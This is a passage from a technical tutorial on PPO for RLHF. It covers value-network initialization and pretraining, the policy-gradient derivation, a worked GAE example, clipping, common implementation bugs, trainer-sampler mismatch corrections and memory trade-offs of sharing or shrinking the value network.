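Many programs also multiply the value loss by a coefficient before adding it to the policy loss. The coefficient is 0.1 in both Huang and colleagues' settings and the Hugging Face defaults. It doesn't replace a separate learning rate. Huang and colleagues trained with AdamW, an optimizer that divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. When the networks share no weights, that division cancels much of the coefficient's effect, so a coefficient of 0.1 slows the value network far less than a learning rate ten times lower would.

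### Starting weights

Huang and colleagues kept the standard practice of initializing the value network as a copy of the reward model, which already represents the features of a response that affect its score. They cite earlier work for the claim that this initialization greatly improves the policy's first gradients and reduces the policy's drift from the original model.

When the value network starts as a copy of the reward model, its early predictions can be wrong because the reward model was trained only on its output at the end-of-sequence token, where the value is zero by definition. The copy's outputs at earlier tokens were never trained directly and are mostly negative, so its first predictions tend to rise toward the end of a response. A rise that appears in most responses is an error in the values, because the average response can't turn out much better than a correct forecast, even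 though a single response can.

A second option is to copy the SFT model and add a scalar head with random weights. This network represents language equally well but has learned nothing about the reward. Its first predictions are arbitrary, though nothing in its initialization makes them rise toward the end of a response. It is the natural choice when a checker supplies the reward, because there is no reward model to copy.

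Zheng and colleagues compared the two starting points for the value network in RLHF, using a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model and a reward model trained on human preferences. Both runs converged to similar results and differed only in how stable the early updates were. They also tried value pretraining, which trains the value network before the policy begins to change, and found that it made optimization more stable. They suggest that early fluctuations occur because the value network is still inaccurate, so the policy's updates have no consistent direction. They recommend value pretraining as a general replacement for learning-rate warmup, the usual practice of starting with small steps. Their final recipe, PPO-max, initializes the value network as a copy of the reward model and then pretrains it.

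The evidence is limited to training curves from one model size, and most of these experiments used a subset of the data and stopped before reaching the best results. The curves show that PPO can recover from either initialization, but not whether people would prefer one of the final policies. In later work on much longer responses, Yuan and colleagues and *VAPO* (2025) report that initializing the value network from the reward model led to shorter outputs and worse performance on reasoning tasks with a checker.

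### Value pretraining step by step

Yuan and colleagues describe the procedure in most detail:

1. Freeze the policy, normally at the SFT model.
2. Sample new responses continuously, score them, and train the value network on the observed returns, with $\lambda$ at 1.
3. Stop when the predictions no longer improve much.
4. Save the value network and load it at the start of each PPO run.

The values don't change while the policy is frozen, so this stage is ordinary regression. The policy is still identical to the reference, so the KL penalties are zero and the network learns only the expected score. It can learn the effect of the penalties later, as the policy moves away from the reference.

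Zheng and colleagues trained until the value loss approached zero. On new responses, the loss can't fall below the variance of the returns, which was 1.71 in the example with three endings. A loss near zero would mean that the outcomes were almost perfectly predictable or that the network had memorized the responses. It is safer to stop when the loss levels off on rollouts that the network hasn't trained on. Yuan and colleagues also monitor explained variance, which they write should become low. Under the usual definition, explained variance is the share of the variation in returns that the predictions account for, so it should rise.

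In their experiments, the loss dropped rapidly and then declined slowly. They interpret the rapid drop as learning the right range of values and the slow decline as learning which tokens make success more likely. To see whether the slow decline matters, they started PPO from networks with different amounts of pretraining and compared the policies after 100 steps. The table shows the percentages correct.

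| Value pretraining steps | Competition math, one attempt | Competition math, at least one success in 32 attempts | Graduate-level science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20.6 | 56.7 | 43.9 |
| 100 | 30.1 | 63.3 | 48.5 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 63.6 | 48.4 |

Going from 50 to 100 steps helped on all three measures, which suggests that correcting the range isn't enough. The researchers recommend 100 steps and suggest that longer pretraining might cause overfitting. The evidence for overfitting is weak, since 150 steps was clearly worse on only one measure. The best number of steps for RLHF could be quite different, because these results come from long math solutions graded by a checker.

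Developers can reuse the saved network for several PPO runs instead of generating the extra rollouts for each one. However, it fits only the policy and reward scale it was trained with. They need to repeat the pretraining if they switch to another SFT model, retrain the reward model, or rescale its scores.

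## Connecting the networks in one PPO update

PPO must use the reward model's score to change the policy's weights, but only text passes between the two networks. Ordinary training calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss by tracing the effect back through every layer. This calculation can't continue back through the step where the program samples a token.

In the Australian example, the policy writes "Canberra" with probability 0.7. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks "Canberra" if the number is below 0.7 and "Sydney" otherwise. A slightly higher probability almost never changes the choice, so the score stays at exactly +1 or −1 and its derivative is zero. But the average score over many draws is $2p - 1$, where $p$ is the probability of "Canberra", so it rises smoothly from 0.40 to 0.42 as $p$ goes from 0.70 to 0.71. Policy-gradient methods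 such as PPO improve this average using a gradient estimated from samples.

### From a score to a gradient

For a given prompt, the expected score is a sum over all possible responses:

$$J = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, R(x,y).$$

The score of a particular response doesn't depend on the policy's weights, so only the probabilities have a gradient. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$,

$$\nabla J = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, R(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[ R(x,y) \sum_{t=0}^{T} \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) \right].$$

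The last expression is an average over the policy's own responses, so a program can estimate it by sampling some of them. The reward model only has to supply a number for each response, and the program never differentiates through it, so a checker can take its place.

A baseline is a quantity $b(s_t)$ that the program subtracts from the score. It may depend on the prompt and the tokens so far, but not on the token the policy is about to choose. Its average contribution to the gradient is

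$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[ b(s_t)\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s_t) \big] = b(s_t) \sum_a \nabla \pi(a \mid s_t) = b(s_t)\, \nabla \sum_a \pi(a \mid s_t) = b(s_t)\, \nabla 1 = 0.$$

The probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients cancel.

The same identity simplifies two other parts of the calculation. Rewards from before token $t$ are already settled when the policy chooses that token, so they act like a baseline, and the program can weight the token by the return $G_t$ instead of the total reward. The program can also treat the KL penalty as a fixed number, because the extra term from differentiating it averages zero. With the value function as the baseline, the gradient becomes

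$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[ \sum_{t=0}^{T} \big(G_t - V(s_t)\big)\, \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) \right].$$

Subtracting the value makes the gradient estimate less noisy. Suppose the reward model gives the Australian prompt an offset of 5, so that "Canberra" scores 6 and "Sydney" scores 4, and the only adjustable weight is the difference between the two logits. The gradient of the log-probability is 0.3 for "Canberra" and −0.7 for "Sydney". Without a baseline, one sample gives an estimate of either 6 × 0.3 = 1.8 or 4 × (−0.7) = −2.8. These average 0.42 with a standard deviation of 2.1, and sampling "Sydney" makes that wrong answer more likely because its score is positive. Subtracting the value, 5.4, changes the two estimates to 0.18 and 0.98. The average is still 0.42, but the standard deviation drops to 0.37.

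Lambert describes the advantage as the weighting with the lowest theoretical variance, which is a good rule of thumb but not exact. With the original scores of +1 and −1, subtracting the value as a baseline raises the standard deviation from 0.18 to 0.37. Learned rewards have arbitrary offsets for each prompt, so the baseline matters more for them than this case suggests.

### The steps of an update

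1. Sample a response to each prompt in the batch, and record which positions hold real text and which hold padding.
2. Run the responses through the policy and the reference policy, and store each token's log-probability under both. The policy's stored values, $\log \pi_{\text{old}}$, stay fixed for the rest of the update.
3. Run the reward model on each prompt and response, and read the score at the end-of-sequence token.
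4. Build the per-token rewards. Each token receives $-\beta$ times its log-ratio, and the last one also receives the score.
5. Run the value network once on each response to get a prediction before every token.
6. Compute the advantages with generalized advantage estimation (GAE), and add the predictions back to get the value network's targets.
7. Normalize the advantages across the batch.
8. Split the batch into minibatches. On each one, take an optimizer step that lowers the clipped policy loss and the value loss. After one or more passes, discard the responses and return to step 1.

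No weights change until the last step. The policy loss then changes the policy's transformer and unembedding layer, and the value loss changes the value network's transformer and scalar head. The program treats the advantages and targets as constants, so the policy loss can't improve itself by altering the value predictions. The reward model and the reference policy stay frozen. (If the policy and value network share a transformer, both losses change it.)

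### Rewards and advantages for four tokens

For example, a response might have four tokens, ending with the end-of-sequence token. The reward model gives it a score of 1.0, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The first token has a log-ratio of 0.5, so its reward is −0.05. The last has a log-ratio of 0.1, so its reward is 1.0 − 0.01 = 0.99. The value network predicts 0.4 before the first token, then 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8 before the next three.

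The one-step error compares each prediction with the reward and the next prediction:

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

For the second token, the error is 0.02 + 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.18. The last token has no next prediction, so its error is 0.99 − 0.8 = 0.19.

| | First token | Second token | Third token | End of sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio | 0.5 | −0.2 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Reward | −0.05 | 0.02 | −0.10 | 0.99 |
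| Value before the token | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| One-step error | 0.05 | −0.18 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Advantage at λ = 0.95 | 0.403 | 0.371 | 0.581 | 0.19 |
| Advantage at λ = 1 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| Value target at λ = 0.95 | 0.803 | 0.871 | 0.881 | 0.99 |

The one-step error is an estimate of the advantage, but it relies heavily on the next prediction. The program could instead wait for more rewards before using a prediction. For the second token, the estimate is −0.18 after one step, 0.22 after two and 0.41 at the end of the response. GAE, which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015, takes a weighted average of these estimates. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the weights are 0.05, 0.0475 and 0.9025, and the average is 0.371.

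Written in terms of the one-step errors, the average becomes

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\, \delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\, \delta_{t+2} + \dots = \delta_t + \lambda\, \hat{A}_{t+1}.$$

The program therefore computes the advantages from last to first. The fourth is 0.19, the third is 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.19 = 0.581, and the first two are calculated the same way. Each value target is the advantage plus the value prediction. All four targets are above the predictions, so minimizing the value loss will raise the predictions.

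The second token's advantage is negative when $\lambda$ is 0 and positive when it is 0.95, changing sign at about 0.38. Training would make the token less likely at 0 and more likely at 0.95. If the value network's drop in prediction from 0.5 to 0.3 was accurate, the second token was a mistake that the third repaired, and a high $\lambda$ credits the second token for the repair. If the 0.3 was just a poor prediction, a low $\lambda$ penalizes a harmless token.

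The baseline proof covers only the value network's prediction before the token. The prediction after the token depends on which token the policy chose, so its errors don't average out and can bias the gradient. When $\lambda$ is 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and the value network serves only as a baseline, so an inaccurate network adds noise but no bias. The balance between noise and bias changes in responses of thousands of tokens, and researchers have developed variants of GAE for them.

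### Normalizing advantages and rewards

Most PPO programs subtract the mean advantage from each advantage and divide by the standard deviation. In a large batch, a single token hardly affects the mean, so the mean acts as another baseline. The division changes only the size of the step, but subtracting the mean can reverse the sign of an advantage. If the four tokens were the whole batch, the advantages at a $\lambda$ of 0.95 would become 0.12, −0.11, 1.40 and −1.42. The update would then make the last token less likely, even though the outcome was better than predicted.

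OpenAI's 2019 code also normalized the rewards before computing advantages. It subtracted the mean, divided by the standard deviation and then added the mean back. When Huang and colleagues tried this, their policies wrote shorter summaries, which GPT-3.5 preferred less often. The summaries may have become shorter because this normalization can add a penalty for every extra token, separate from the KL penalty. In the four-token example, the mean reward is 0.215 and the standard deviation is 0.45, so a reward of zero would become −0.215/0.45 + 0.215, or about −0.26. With a negative mean reward, the formula would instead favor longer responses.

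### The clipped policy loss

The log-probabilities in the policy gradient belong to the policy that wrote the responses. After one optimizer step, the policy is slightly different, and the program would have to discard the batch. PPO reuses it by weighting each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = \exp\big(\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)\big).$$

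This is importance sampling, a way of estimating an average under one distribution from samples of another. A token that has become 10% more likely counts 10% more. The correction is incomplete, because it adjusts for the choice of the token but not for the changed probability of reaching its prefix. PPO therefore also limits how far each ratio can profitably move. With $\epsilon$ as the clip range, it maximizes the average of

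$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\big),$$

and the policy loss is the negative of this.

The third token has an advantage of 0.581 before normalization. Suppose earlier steps have raised its ratio to 1.3 and the clip range is 0.2. The unclipped term is 1.3 × 0.581 = 0.755, and the clipped term is 1.2 × 0.581 = 0.697. The objective uses the smaller term, which does not depend on the policy's weights, so the token contributes no gradient unless its ratio falls below 1.2.

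| | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | Gradient raises the probability | Gradient raises the probability | No gradient |
| Negative advantage | No gradient | Gradient lowers the probability | Gradient lowers the probability |

Clipping removes a token's gradient only when the token's probability has already moved far enough in the desired direction. If the probability has moved the wrong way, the gradient still pushes it back.

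A token's ratio can leave the clip range because all tokens share the same weights. Gradients from other tokens can carry it past 1.2, and nothing in the loss pulls it back. In their earlier reproduction of OpenAI's 2019 code, Huang and colleagues recorded ratios from 0.74 to 1.23 after two epochs with the original version of the Adam optimizer, and PPO clipped about 0.5% of the tokens. With PyTorch's version of Adam, the ratios ran from 0.40 to 1.81 and PPO clipped 2%. Both versions add a small constant to each step's divisor, but PyTorch's constant is effectively much smaller early in training, so its first steps are larger. Copying the original formula brought the range back to 0.73 to 1.25. The difference between the versions had little effect on the smallest GPT-2 but caused large jumps in KL with GPT-2 XL.

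A relative limit also allows a much smaller absolute change for rare tokens. A token with probability 0.30 can rise to 0.36 before its gradient stops, but one with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. *DAPO* raised the upper limit to 1.28, which lets unlikely tokens rise somewhat more. For a negative advantage and a high ratio, the standard formula has no limit, so a single token can dominate the gradient. According to Lambert, the open-source framework verl by default adds a second clip at a ratio of 3.

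Programs also differ in how they average the loss over tokens. Averaging within each response first gives every token in a four-token response a weight of 1/4 and every token in a seven-token response a weight of 1/7. Averaging over all tokens in the batch gives every token equal weight, so longer responses have more influence on the loss.

### Settings in practice

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used batches of 512 episodes, each with one prompt and one response, and split each batch into 8 minibatches of 64. Each pass over a batch therefore takes 8 optimizer steps, and only the first uses responses from exactly the current policy. They set the clip range to 0.2 and $\beta$ to 0.02, and used no discount.

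Huang and colleagues also used 512 episodes and a clip range of 0.2, but they didn't split the batch into minibatches, so their four passes over it took four optimizer steps. Their million responses came from 116,722 prompts, so each prompt came up eight or nine times.

Taking more optimizer steps per batch saves computation, because generating text is slow, but it moves the policy further from the one that generated the responses. Tülu 3, an open training recipe, used four passes over each batch for its models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, but only one for its 405-billion-parameter model, to keep training stable. With a single optimizer step per batch, every ratio is 1 and clipping never takes effect, so the PPO gradient equals the ordinary policy gradient. Only the KL penalty and the learning rate then limit how much the policy changes.

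### Wiring errors and their traces in the logs

A PPO program can run for days with its networks connected wrongly. The reward may still rise, because a partly wrong gradient can point in roughly the direction that increases it. The table lists common errors and the measurements that reveal them.

| Error | What the logs show |
|---|---|
| Responses lack an end-of-sequence token | Lengths pile up at the limit, and scores become erratic or pile up at the fixed penalty |
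| The program reads padding as text | The same response gets different log-probabilities or scores in different batches |
| The log-probabilities before and during the update don't match | Ratios differ from 1 on the first optimizer step |
| The ratio uses the reference policy's log-probabilities | First-step ratios start at 1 early in the run and spread out as the KL grows |
| The KL penalty has the wrong sign | KL rises steadily, and the average return exceeds the average score |
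| The sampling software's probabilities differ from the trainer's | The two log-probabilities of a token differ at identical weights |

The reward model's outputs before the end-of-sequence token are usually negative. If responses reach the length limit and the program has no fixed penalty for them, a sudden group of very low scores may therefore appear in the logs. Plotting the share of responses that end with the end-of-sequence token makes the cause clear. If this share is low from the first batch, supervised training probably ignored that token.

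Padding must not count toward the token positions the transformer uses. For a one-token prompt, two padding tokens and a three-token response, the 2019 code that Huang and colleagues reproduced numbers the positions 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, so the response starts at position 1, as if the padding weren't there. Padding can also affect the returns. If ten padding tokens after the four-token response each carried a penalty of 0.03, every real token's return would fall by 0.3, and the first token's return would drop from 0.86 to 0.56.

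To test for this, developers can score the same response alone and in a padded batch. Tiny differences are normal. Huang and colleagues found that moving the padding from one side to the other changed a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model's average score by only about 0.0005.

On the first optimizer step of every batch, the policy hasn't changed, so each ratio should be 1 and the clip fraction zero. Dropout moves the ratios away from 1, and so does a mismatch between the temperatures used in sampling and training. If the program samples the Australian answer at a temperature of 0.7 but the trainer ignores the temperature, the ratios for "Canberra" and "Sydney" start at 0.91 and 1.31, and the second is already outside the clip range.

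The reference policy is easy to confuse with the old policy because both are earlier versions of the current one. The KL penalty uses the reference policy's log-probabilities, while the ratio uses those of the old policy, which generated the batch. If the four-token example used the reference policy in both places, the first-step ratios would be 1.65, 0.82, 2.72 and 1.11. The first and third tokens have positive advantages and ratios above 1.2, so they would get no gradient. A short test run might not reveal this error, since the two policies are identical at the start of training.

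A penalty with the wrong sign rewards the policy for moving away from the reference. The example in *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* makes this mistake by adding $\beta$ times the log-ratio to the reward instead of subtracting it. In the four-token response, the log-ratios add up to 1.4, so the correct return is 1.0 − 0.14 = 0.86, while the wrong sign gives 1.14. The average KL can't be negative, so penalized returns should average no more than the scores.

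### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Many projects generate text with one program, such as vLLM, and compute gradients with another, such as FSDP. Even with identical weights, the two can assign different probabilities to the same token, because they add numbers in different orders and sometimes at different precision, so their rounding errors differ. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) measures the gap as the trainer's log-probability minus the sampler's, and reports that the most likely token sometimes differs between the two.

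Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of their subnetworks, and a rounding error can change which ones are selected. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found mostly small differences between training and inference in an ordinary dense model, but occasional very large ones in a mixture-of-experts model.

Whether the PPO ratio shows the gap between trainer and sampler depends on where the program gets $\log \pi_{\text{old}}$. If it takes these values from the sampler, the ratios on the first step differ from 1. If it recomputes them with the trainer, as Lambert says careful implementations do, the ratios start at 1 even though the responses still come from a different distribution, so the program needs to log the gap separately.

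In 2025, Yao and colleagues proposed a correction called truncated importance sampling, which multiplies each token's loss by the ratio of the trainer's old probability to the sampler's, up to a cap that is often 2. If the trainer gives a token a probability of 0.30 and the sampler gave it 0.10, the ratio is 3, so the loss is multiplied by 2. IcePop, another method from 2025, drops tokens whose ratio lies outside a fixed interval. Other researchers that year reduced the gap between the two probabilities by training in a 16-bit number format with finer precision or by making the trainer reuse the sampler's choice of subnetworks.

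Yu and colleagues argue that a fixed cap treats likely and unlikely tokens inconsistently. If $p$ is the trainer's probability and the trainer's odds for the token are $d$ times the sampler's, the weight is

$$k = p + (1-p)\,d.$$

With $d = 2$, the weight is 1.70 for a token of probability 0.30 but only 1.05 for one of probability 0.95. A fixed cap on the weight therefore acts mostly on unlikely tokens, even when the disagreement is just as large for likely ones. The proposed method limits $d$ instead, so the cap on the weight is lower for more likely tokens. For each of three mixture-of-experts models, it had a higher average on five math benchmarks than the other corrections tested.

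Score centering, which Marek and Ryabinin proposed in 2026, addresses a case where the baseline proof fails. The gradients of the log-probabilities average to zero only when the tokens are sampled from the trainer's own distribution. If the trainer gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.70 but the sampler picks it with probability 0.75, the average gradient for its logit is 0.75 × 0.3 − 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.05. Any constant in the advantages then pushes the policy in a direction unrelated to which answer was better. Score centering subtracts this average at every position. Storing the sampler's whole distribution would take a lot of space, so programs save only the probabilities of its most likely tokens and approximate the rest.

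The best correction depends on the cause of the gap. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) compared two causes on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle with a checker. One sampler stored its weights at 8-bit precision. The other kept its initial weights for all 40 training steps, an extreme case of asynchronous training. The table shows the percentage of test problems that a 0.6-billion-parameter model solved. The model scored 8.2% before training and 46.5% after training without either problem.

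| Correction | Low-precision sampler | Outdated sampler |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain policy gradient) | 26.4 | 0.2 |
| PPO clipping, old probabilities from the trainer | 26.2 | 0.0 |
| Truncated importance sampling | 43.2 | 20.9 |
| Score centering | 46.5 | 12.2 |
| Both | 46.0 | 32.0 |

PPO did no better than the plain policy gradient with either sampler. Its ratio compared two versions of the trainer, so it couldn't correct for the sampler's different probabilities. Clipping still helped with the low-precision sampler, where PPO without it scored 0.0%. Score centering fully corrected for the low-precision sampler's errors, but no correction came close to normal training when the sampler used outdated weights. Li and colleagues explain that rounding differences stay about the same size, whereas outdated weights fall further behind with every update, and the resulting errors affect the next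 update. Their method also copies the current weights to the sampler when the importance weights become too uneven. In their larger model, which has 1.7 billion parameters, this prevented collapses that clipping alone did not.

These experiments used a group baseline, which sets the average advantage to zero for each prompt but not for each prefix. An accurate value network would bring the average close to zero at every prefix, which would largely eliminate the push that score centering removes. PPO with a good value network may therefore tolerate a mismatched sampler better, but this comparison didn't include a value network.

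*Beyond Precision* (2026) reports that correcting the gap by truncating or dropping importance weights sometimes only delayed a run's collapse, and it proposes a learning-rate schedule instead. Most of this work concerns long solutions graded by a checker, where small differences add up over thousands of tokens. They can accumulate much less in a 53-token summary, so RLHF projects with short responses can measure the gap first and add a correction only if it is large.

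## Choosing the size of each network and what they share

The four networks in a PPO run often have the same number of parameters, but each of the two being trained takes about eight times as much memory as a frozen one. A frozen network stores only its weights, which take 2 bytes each in a 16-bit format. Mixed-precision training with Adam usually stores five numbers per parameter, which take about 16 bytes in total.

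| Stored for each trained parameter | Bytes |
|---|---|
| 16-bit weight, for computing outputs | 2 |
| 16-bit gradient | 2 |
| 32-bit copy of the weight, precise enough to record small steps | 4 |
| Adam's running average of the gradient | 4 |
| Adam's running average of the squared gradient | 4 |

Each parameter being trained takes 16 bytes of memory. If all four networks have 7 billion parameters, the policy and the value network need 112 GB each, and the reference policy and the reward model, which are not being trained, need 14 GB each. The total is 252 GB. A common graphics processor (GPU) has 80 GB, so training software divides the total among several. On eight GPUs, each would hold 31.5 GB.

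This leaves out activations, the intermediate results that training keeps in order to compute gradients. It also leaves out the sampling cache, which stores two vectors per layer for every token so that the policy doesn't have to reprocess the whole text each time it adds one. In a typical older 7-billion-parameter model, with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, the cache takes 2 × 32 × 4,096 × 2 bytes, or about 0.5 MB per token. Generating 512 responses of 1,000 tokens all at once would need 268 GB. (Many newer models store smaller vectors.)

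Dropping the value network saves 112 of the 252 GB, compared with 14 GB for the reference policy. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a separate value network as essentially doubling the memory for training, which is correct if we count only the networks being trained. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, found that value networks are worth their extra computation mainly at small compute budgets, so one that needs fewer resources might be worth keeping more often. Developers can reduce the resources it needs by sharing the policy's weights, using a smaller network, or training only a small set of added weights.

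### One transformer with two heads

In the shared layout, the policy's transformer has a scalar head for predicting value alongside its unembedding layer. The head adds about 4,096 weights to the transformer's 7 billion, and a single pass computes both the policy and value outputs. Total memory falls from 252 to 140 GB. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sharing can also improve the hidden vectors, but the two tasks may need different features, and if the value loss dominates, the vectors may become good for predicting returns but poor for choosing actions.

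Ziegler and colleagues used one transformer for both the policy and the value network. Stiennon and colleagues gave the value network its own weights so that its updates wouldn't partly destroy the pretrained policy early in training. In their comparison, separate networks reached a higher reward than a shared one. Protecting the policy may not explain the whole difference, because separate weights also let the value network start as a copy of the reward model. A shared network can't start that way because it also has to write text.

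The gradients show how the damage could happen. For a prediction $v = w \cdot h$ and a loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}(v - G)^2$, where $G$ is the return,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = (v - G)\,h, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = (v - G)\,w.$$

When the policy and value networks share a transformer, the gradient of the value loss also changes the weights that produce the text. This gradient is largest at the start of training, when the value predictions are furthest from the returns.

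*S3AC* (2026), a method for training reasoning models, reports much larger gradients for the value network than for the policy, with the new scalar head's gradient dominating early in training. If the 4,096 entries of $h$ have magnitudes around 1, $h$ has a length of about 64, while a head with the usual random weights has a length of about 1. The head's gradient is then about 64 times as large as the gradient passed back to the transformer. Many programs shrink all gradients together when their combined length exceeds 1, so a large head gradient also shrinks the transformer's. *S3AC* raises this limit to 10 for its value network. In a shared network, the same shrinking would presumably slow the policy's training too.

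Sharing also limits the choice of training settings. *S3AC* trains the value network at five times the policy's learning rate and makes two passes over each batch instead of one. A shared transformer has only one set of weights, so it can't have separate learning rates for the policy and the value network.

### Keeping the value loss out of the transformer

A program can share one transformer between the policy and value networks and keep the value loss from changing it by blocking that loss's gradients at the hidden vector. The value loss then trains only the scalar head. *ADAPT* (2026), a navigation system built on a language model, does this. In *A New Perspective on Transformers in Online Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2025), training on control tasks collapsed when both losses updated a shared transformer, but blocking the value network's gradients worked about as well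 as using separate transformers.

The drawback is that the head can use only what the policy's hidden vectors already contain. For math problems, they seem to contain a lot of useful information. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, replaced the value network with a linear regression that predicts the policy's average score on a prompt from its hidden vectors and its uncertainty about each token. They sampled two responses per prompt and computed each response's baseline from the other's features. A response's own features depend on the tokens the policy chose, so using them for its baseline would bias the gradient.

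With a 4-billion-parameter policy, this regression method averaged 50.1% on seven math benchmarks, compared with 49.3% for PPO with a value network as large as the policy. The 0.8-point gap is too small to show that the regression is better, but the regression takes almost no compute to train. Using each response's own features reduced its average to 40.7%. The method gives only one baseline for the whole response, so it can't divide credit among tokens. Choi and colleagues used rewards from a checker and leave open whether hidden vectors can also predict graded, noisier rewards, which include a reward model's scores.

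### Sharing every weight

Liang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *SAPO*, let both losses update the whole model. Their method doesn't even add a scalar head. It reserves two vocabulary entries that the policy never writes and reads the value from the difference between their logits:

$$V(s) = R_{\max}\,\frac{z_{+} - z_{-}}{\tau},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the scale of the returns and $\tau$ is a fixed constant. The tasks take many turns, and the program reads one value before each response and another after it. The second reading only provides extra training for the value prediction and doesn't enter the advantages.

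The model learns targets divided by $R_{\max}$. If success earns 10 points, the target is at most 1, and the two logits need to differ by only a tenth as much as they would without the division. The researchers suspect that large differences would disturb the pretrained logits. The table shows success rates on household tasks in a text game (ALFWorld) and on a simulated shopping site (WebShop), averaged over three runs.

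| Policy parameters | ALFWorld, PPO | ALFWorld, SAPO | ALFWorld, SAPO with unscaled targets | WebShop, PPO | WebShop, SAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 93.0% | 94.6% | 80.5% | 65.6% | 66.0% |
| 7 billion | 95.8% | 96.1% | 85.7% | 82.3% | 83.6% |
| 14 billion | 97.9% | 98.7% | not tested | 84.8% | 84.4% |

SAPO matched PPO at every size. The drop of 10 to 14 points without scaling supports Stiennon and colleagues' concern by showing that a value loss on shared weights can hurt the policy when the value targets are large. Peak memory fell by 15 to 36%, and each training iteration took about 23% less time. Sharing should nearly halve the memory needed for weights and optimizer state, but it doesn't shrink the sampling cache, so the total saving is smaller.

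These rewards came from the environment and had a known maximum. With a learned reward, developers would have to estimate a scale, and differences in the reward's offset from prompt to prompt could still make some targets large.

### Smaller reward models and value networks

The networks don't have to be the same size. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT policies of up to 175 billion parameters with a single 6-billion-parameter reward model and a value network of the same size. Reward models with 175 billion parameters trained less stably, which made them poor starting points for the value network, and they would have greatly increased the compute PPO needed. If the policy and value networks, which are being trained, take 16 bytes per parameter and the frozen reward and reference models take 2, four 175-billion-parameter networks need 6,300 GB of memory. With the smaller reward model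 and value network, the total is about 3,260 GB.

The reward model is frozen during PPO, so its size affects memory use much less than the value network's does. The 112 GB that a 7-billion-parameter value network occupies could hold a frozen reward model of 56 billion parameters. Training that reward model beforehand would still take 16 bytes of memory per parameter.

Vocabulary also restricts the choice of networks. A reward model can split text into its own tokens, but a value network has to make a prediction before each of the policy's tokens, so it normally comes from the same model family as the policy.

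*Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tested how small the value network can be, using Qwen3 models on math problems with a checker for the answers. A single 0.6-billion-parameter value network improved an 8-billion-parameter policy, but less than a full-size one did. A single 1.7-billion-parameter value network could guide the 8-billion-parameter policy but not a 14-billion-parameter one, which needed a 4-billion-parameter value network.

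Their method averages the predictions of two small value networks. Two copies of one pretrained model, trained on the same data, made nearly identical predictions, so averaging them helped little. The researchers therefore split the responses to every prompt into two halves and trained each network on one half. Both networks see every prompt, but they learn from different outcomes. The method also changes the policy update in two ways:

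- It ignores the advantages at the 20% of positions where the two networks agree most, on the theory that the policy has little left to learn there.
- It leaves the 20% where they disagree most out of an entropy bonus, which encourages more varied tokens.

With this method, two 1.7-billion-parameter value networks guided the 14-billion-parameter policy. Peak memory was about 20% lower than with a full-size value network, and each step took about 20 seconds less. Accuracy was about 3 points higher than with ordinary PPO for the 8- and 14-billion-parameter policies, and more than 6 points higher for a 4-billion-parameter one. Making the value networks larger kept improving the results, but adding a third did not help as much.

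The gains over PPO came partly from the two changes to the policy update, so they don't show that small value networks are better than large ones. One of those changes, ignoring the advantages where the networks agree, added about 6 points in one test. The method needs many responses per prompt, and 32 worked well, so developers who otherwise sample one would have less varied prompts in each batch.

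Giving the value network extra information can make up for its smaller size. In *Privy to the Foil*, Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave the value network two other responses to the same prompt, normally one correct and one incorrect, and labeled them as such. The policy never sees these responses. The table compares average accuracy on five math benchmarks. The small value networks have 0.6 billion parameters for the 4-billion-parameter policy and 1.7 billion for the 8-billion-parameter one.

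| Policy parameters | PPO, full-size value network | With labeled responses, full-size | With labeled responses, small |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 43.5% | 50.3% | 47.8% |
| 8 billion | 47.9% | 51.6% | 49.9% |

The small networks with labeled responses also predicted returns better than ordinary full-size ones, with explained variance of 0.655 and 0.632, compared with 0.446 and 0.564. The value network's longer input, which includes two extra responses, offsets some of the saving. In RLHF, the reward model's scores could replace the labels, but the labels in these experiments came only from a checker.

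### Adapters on shared base weights

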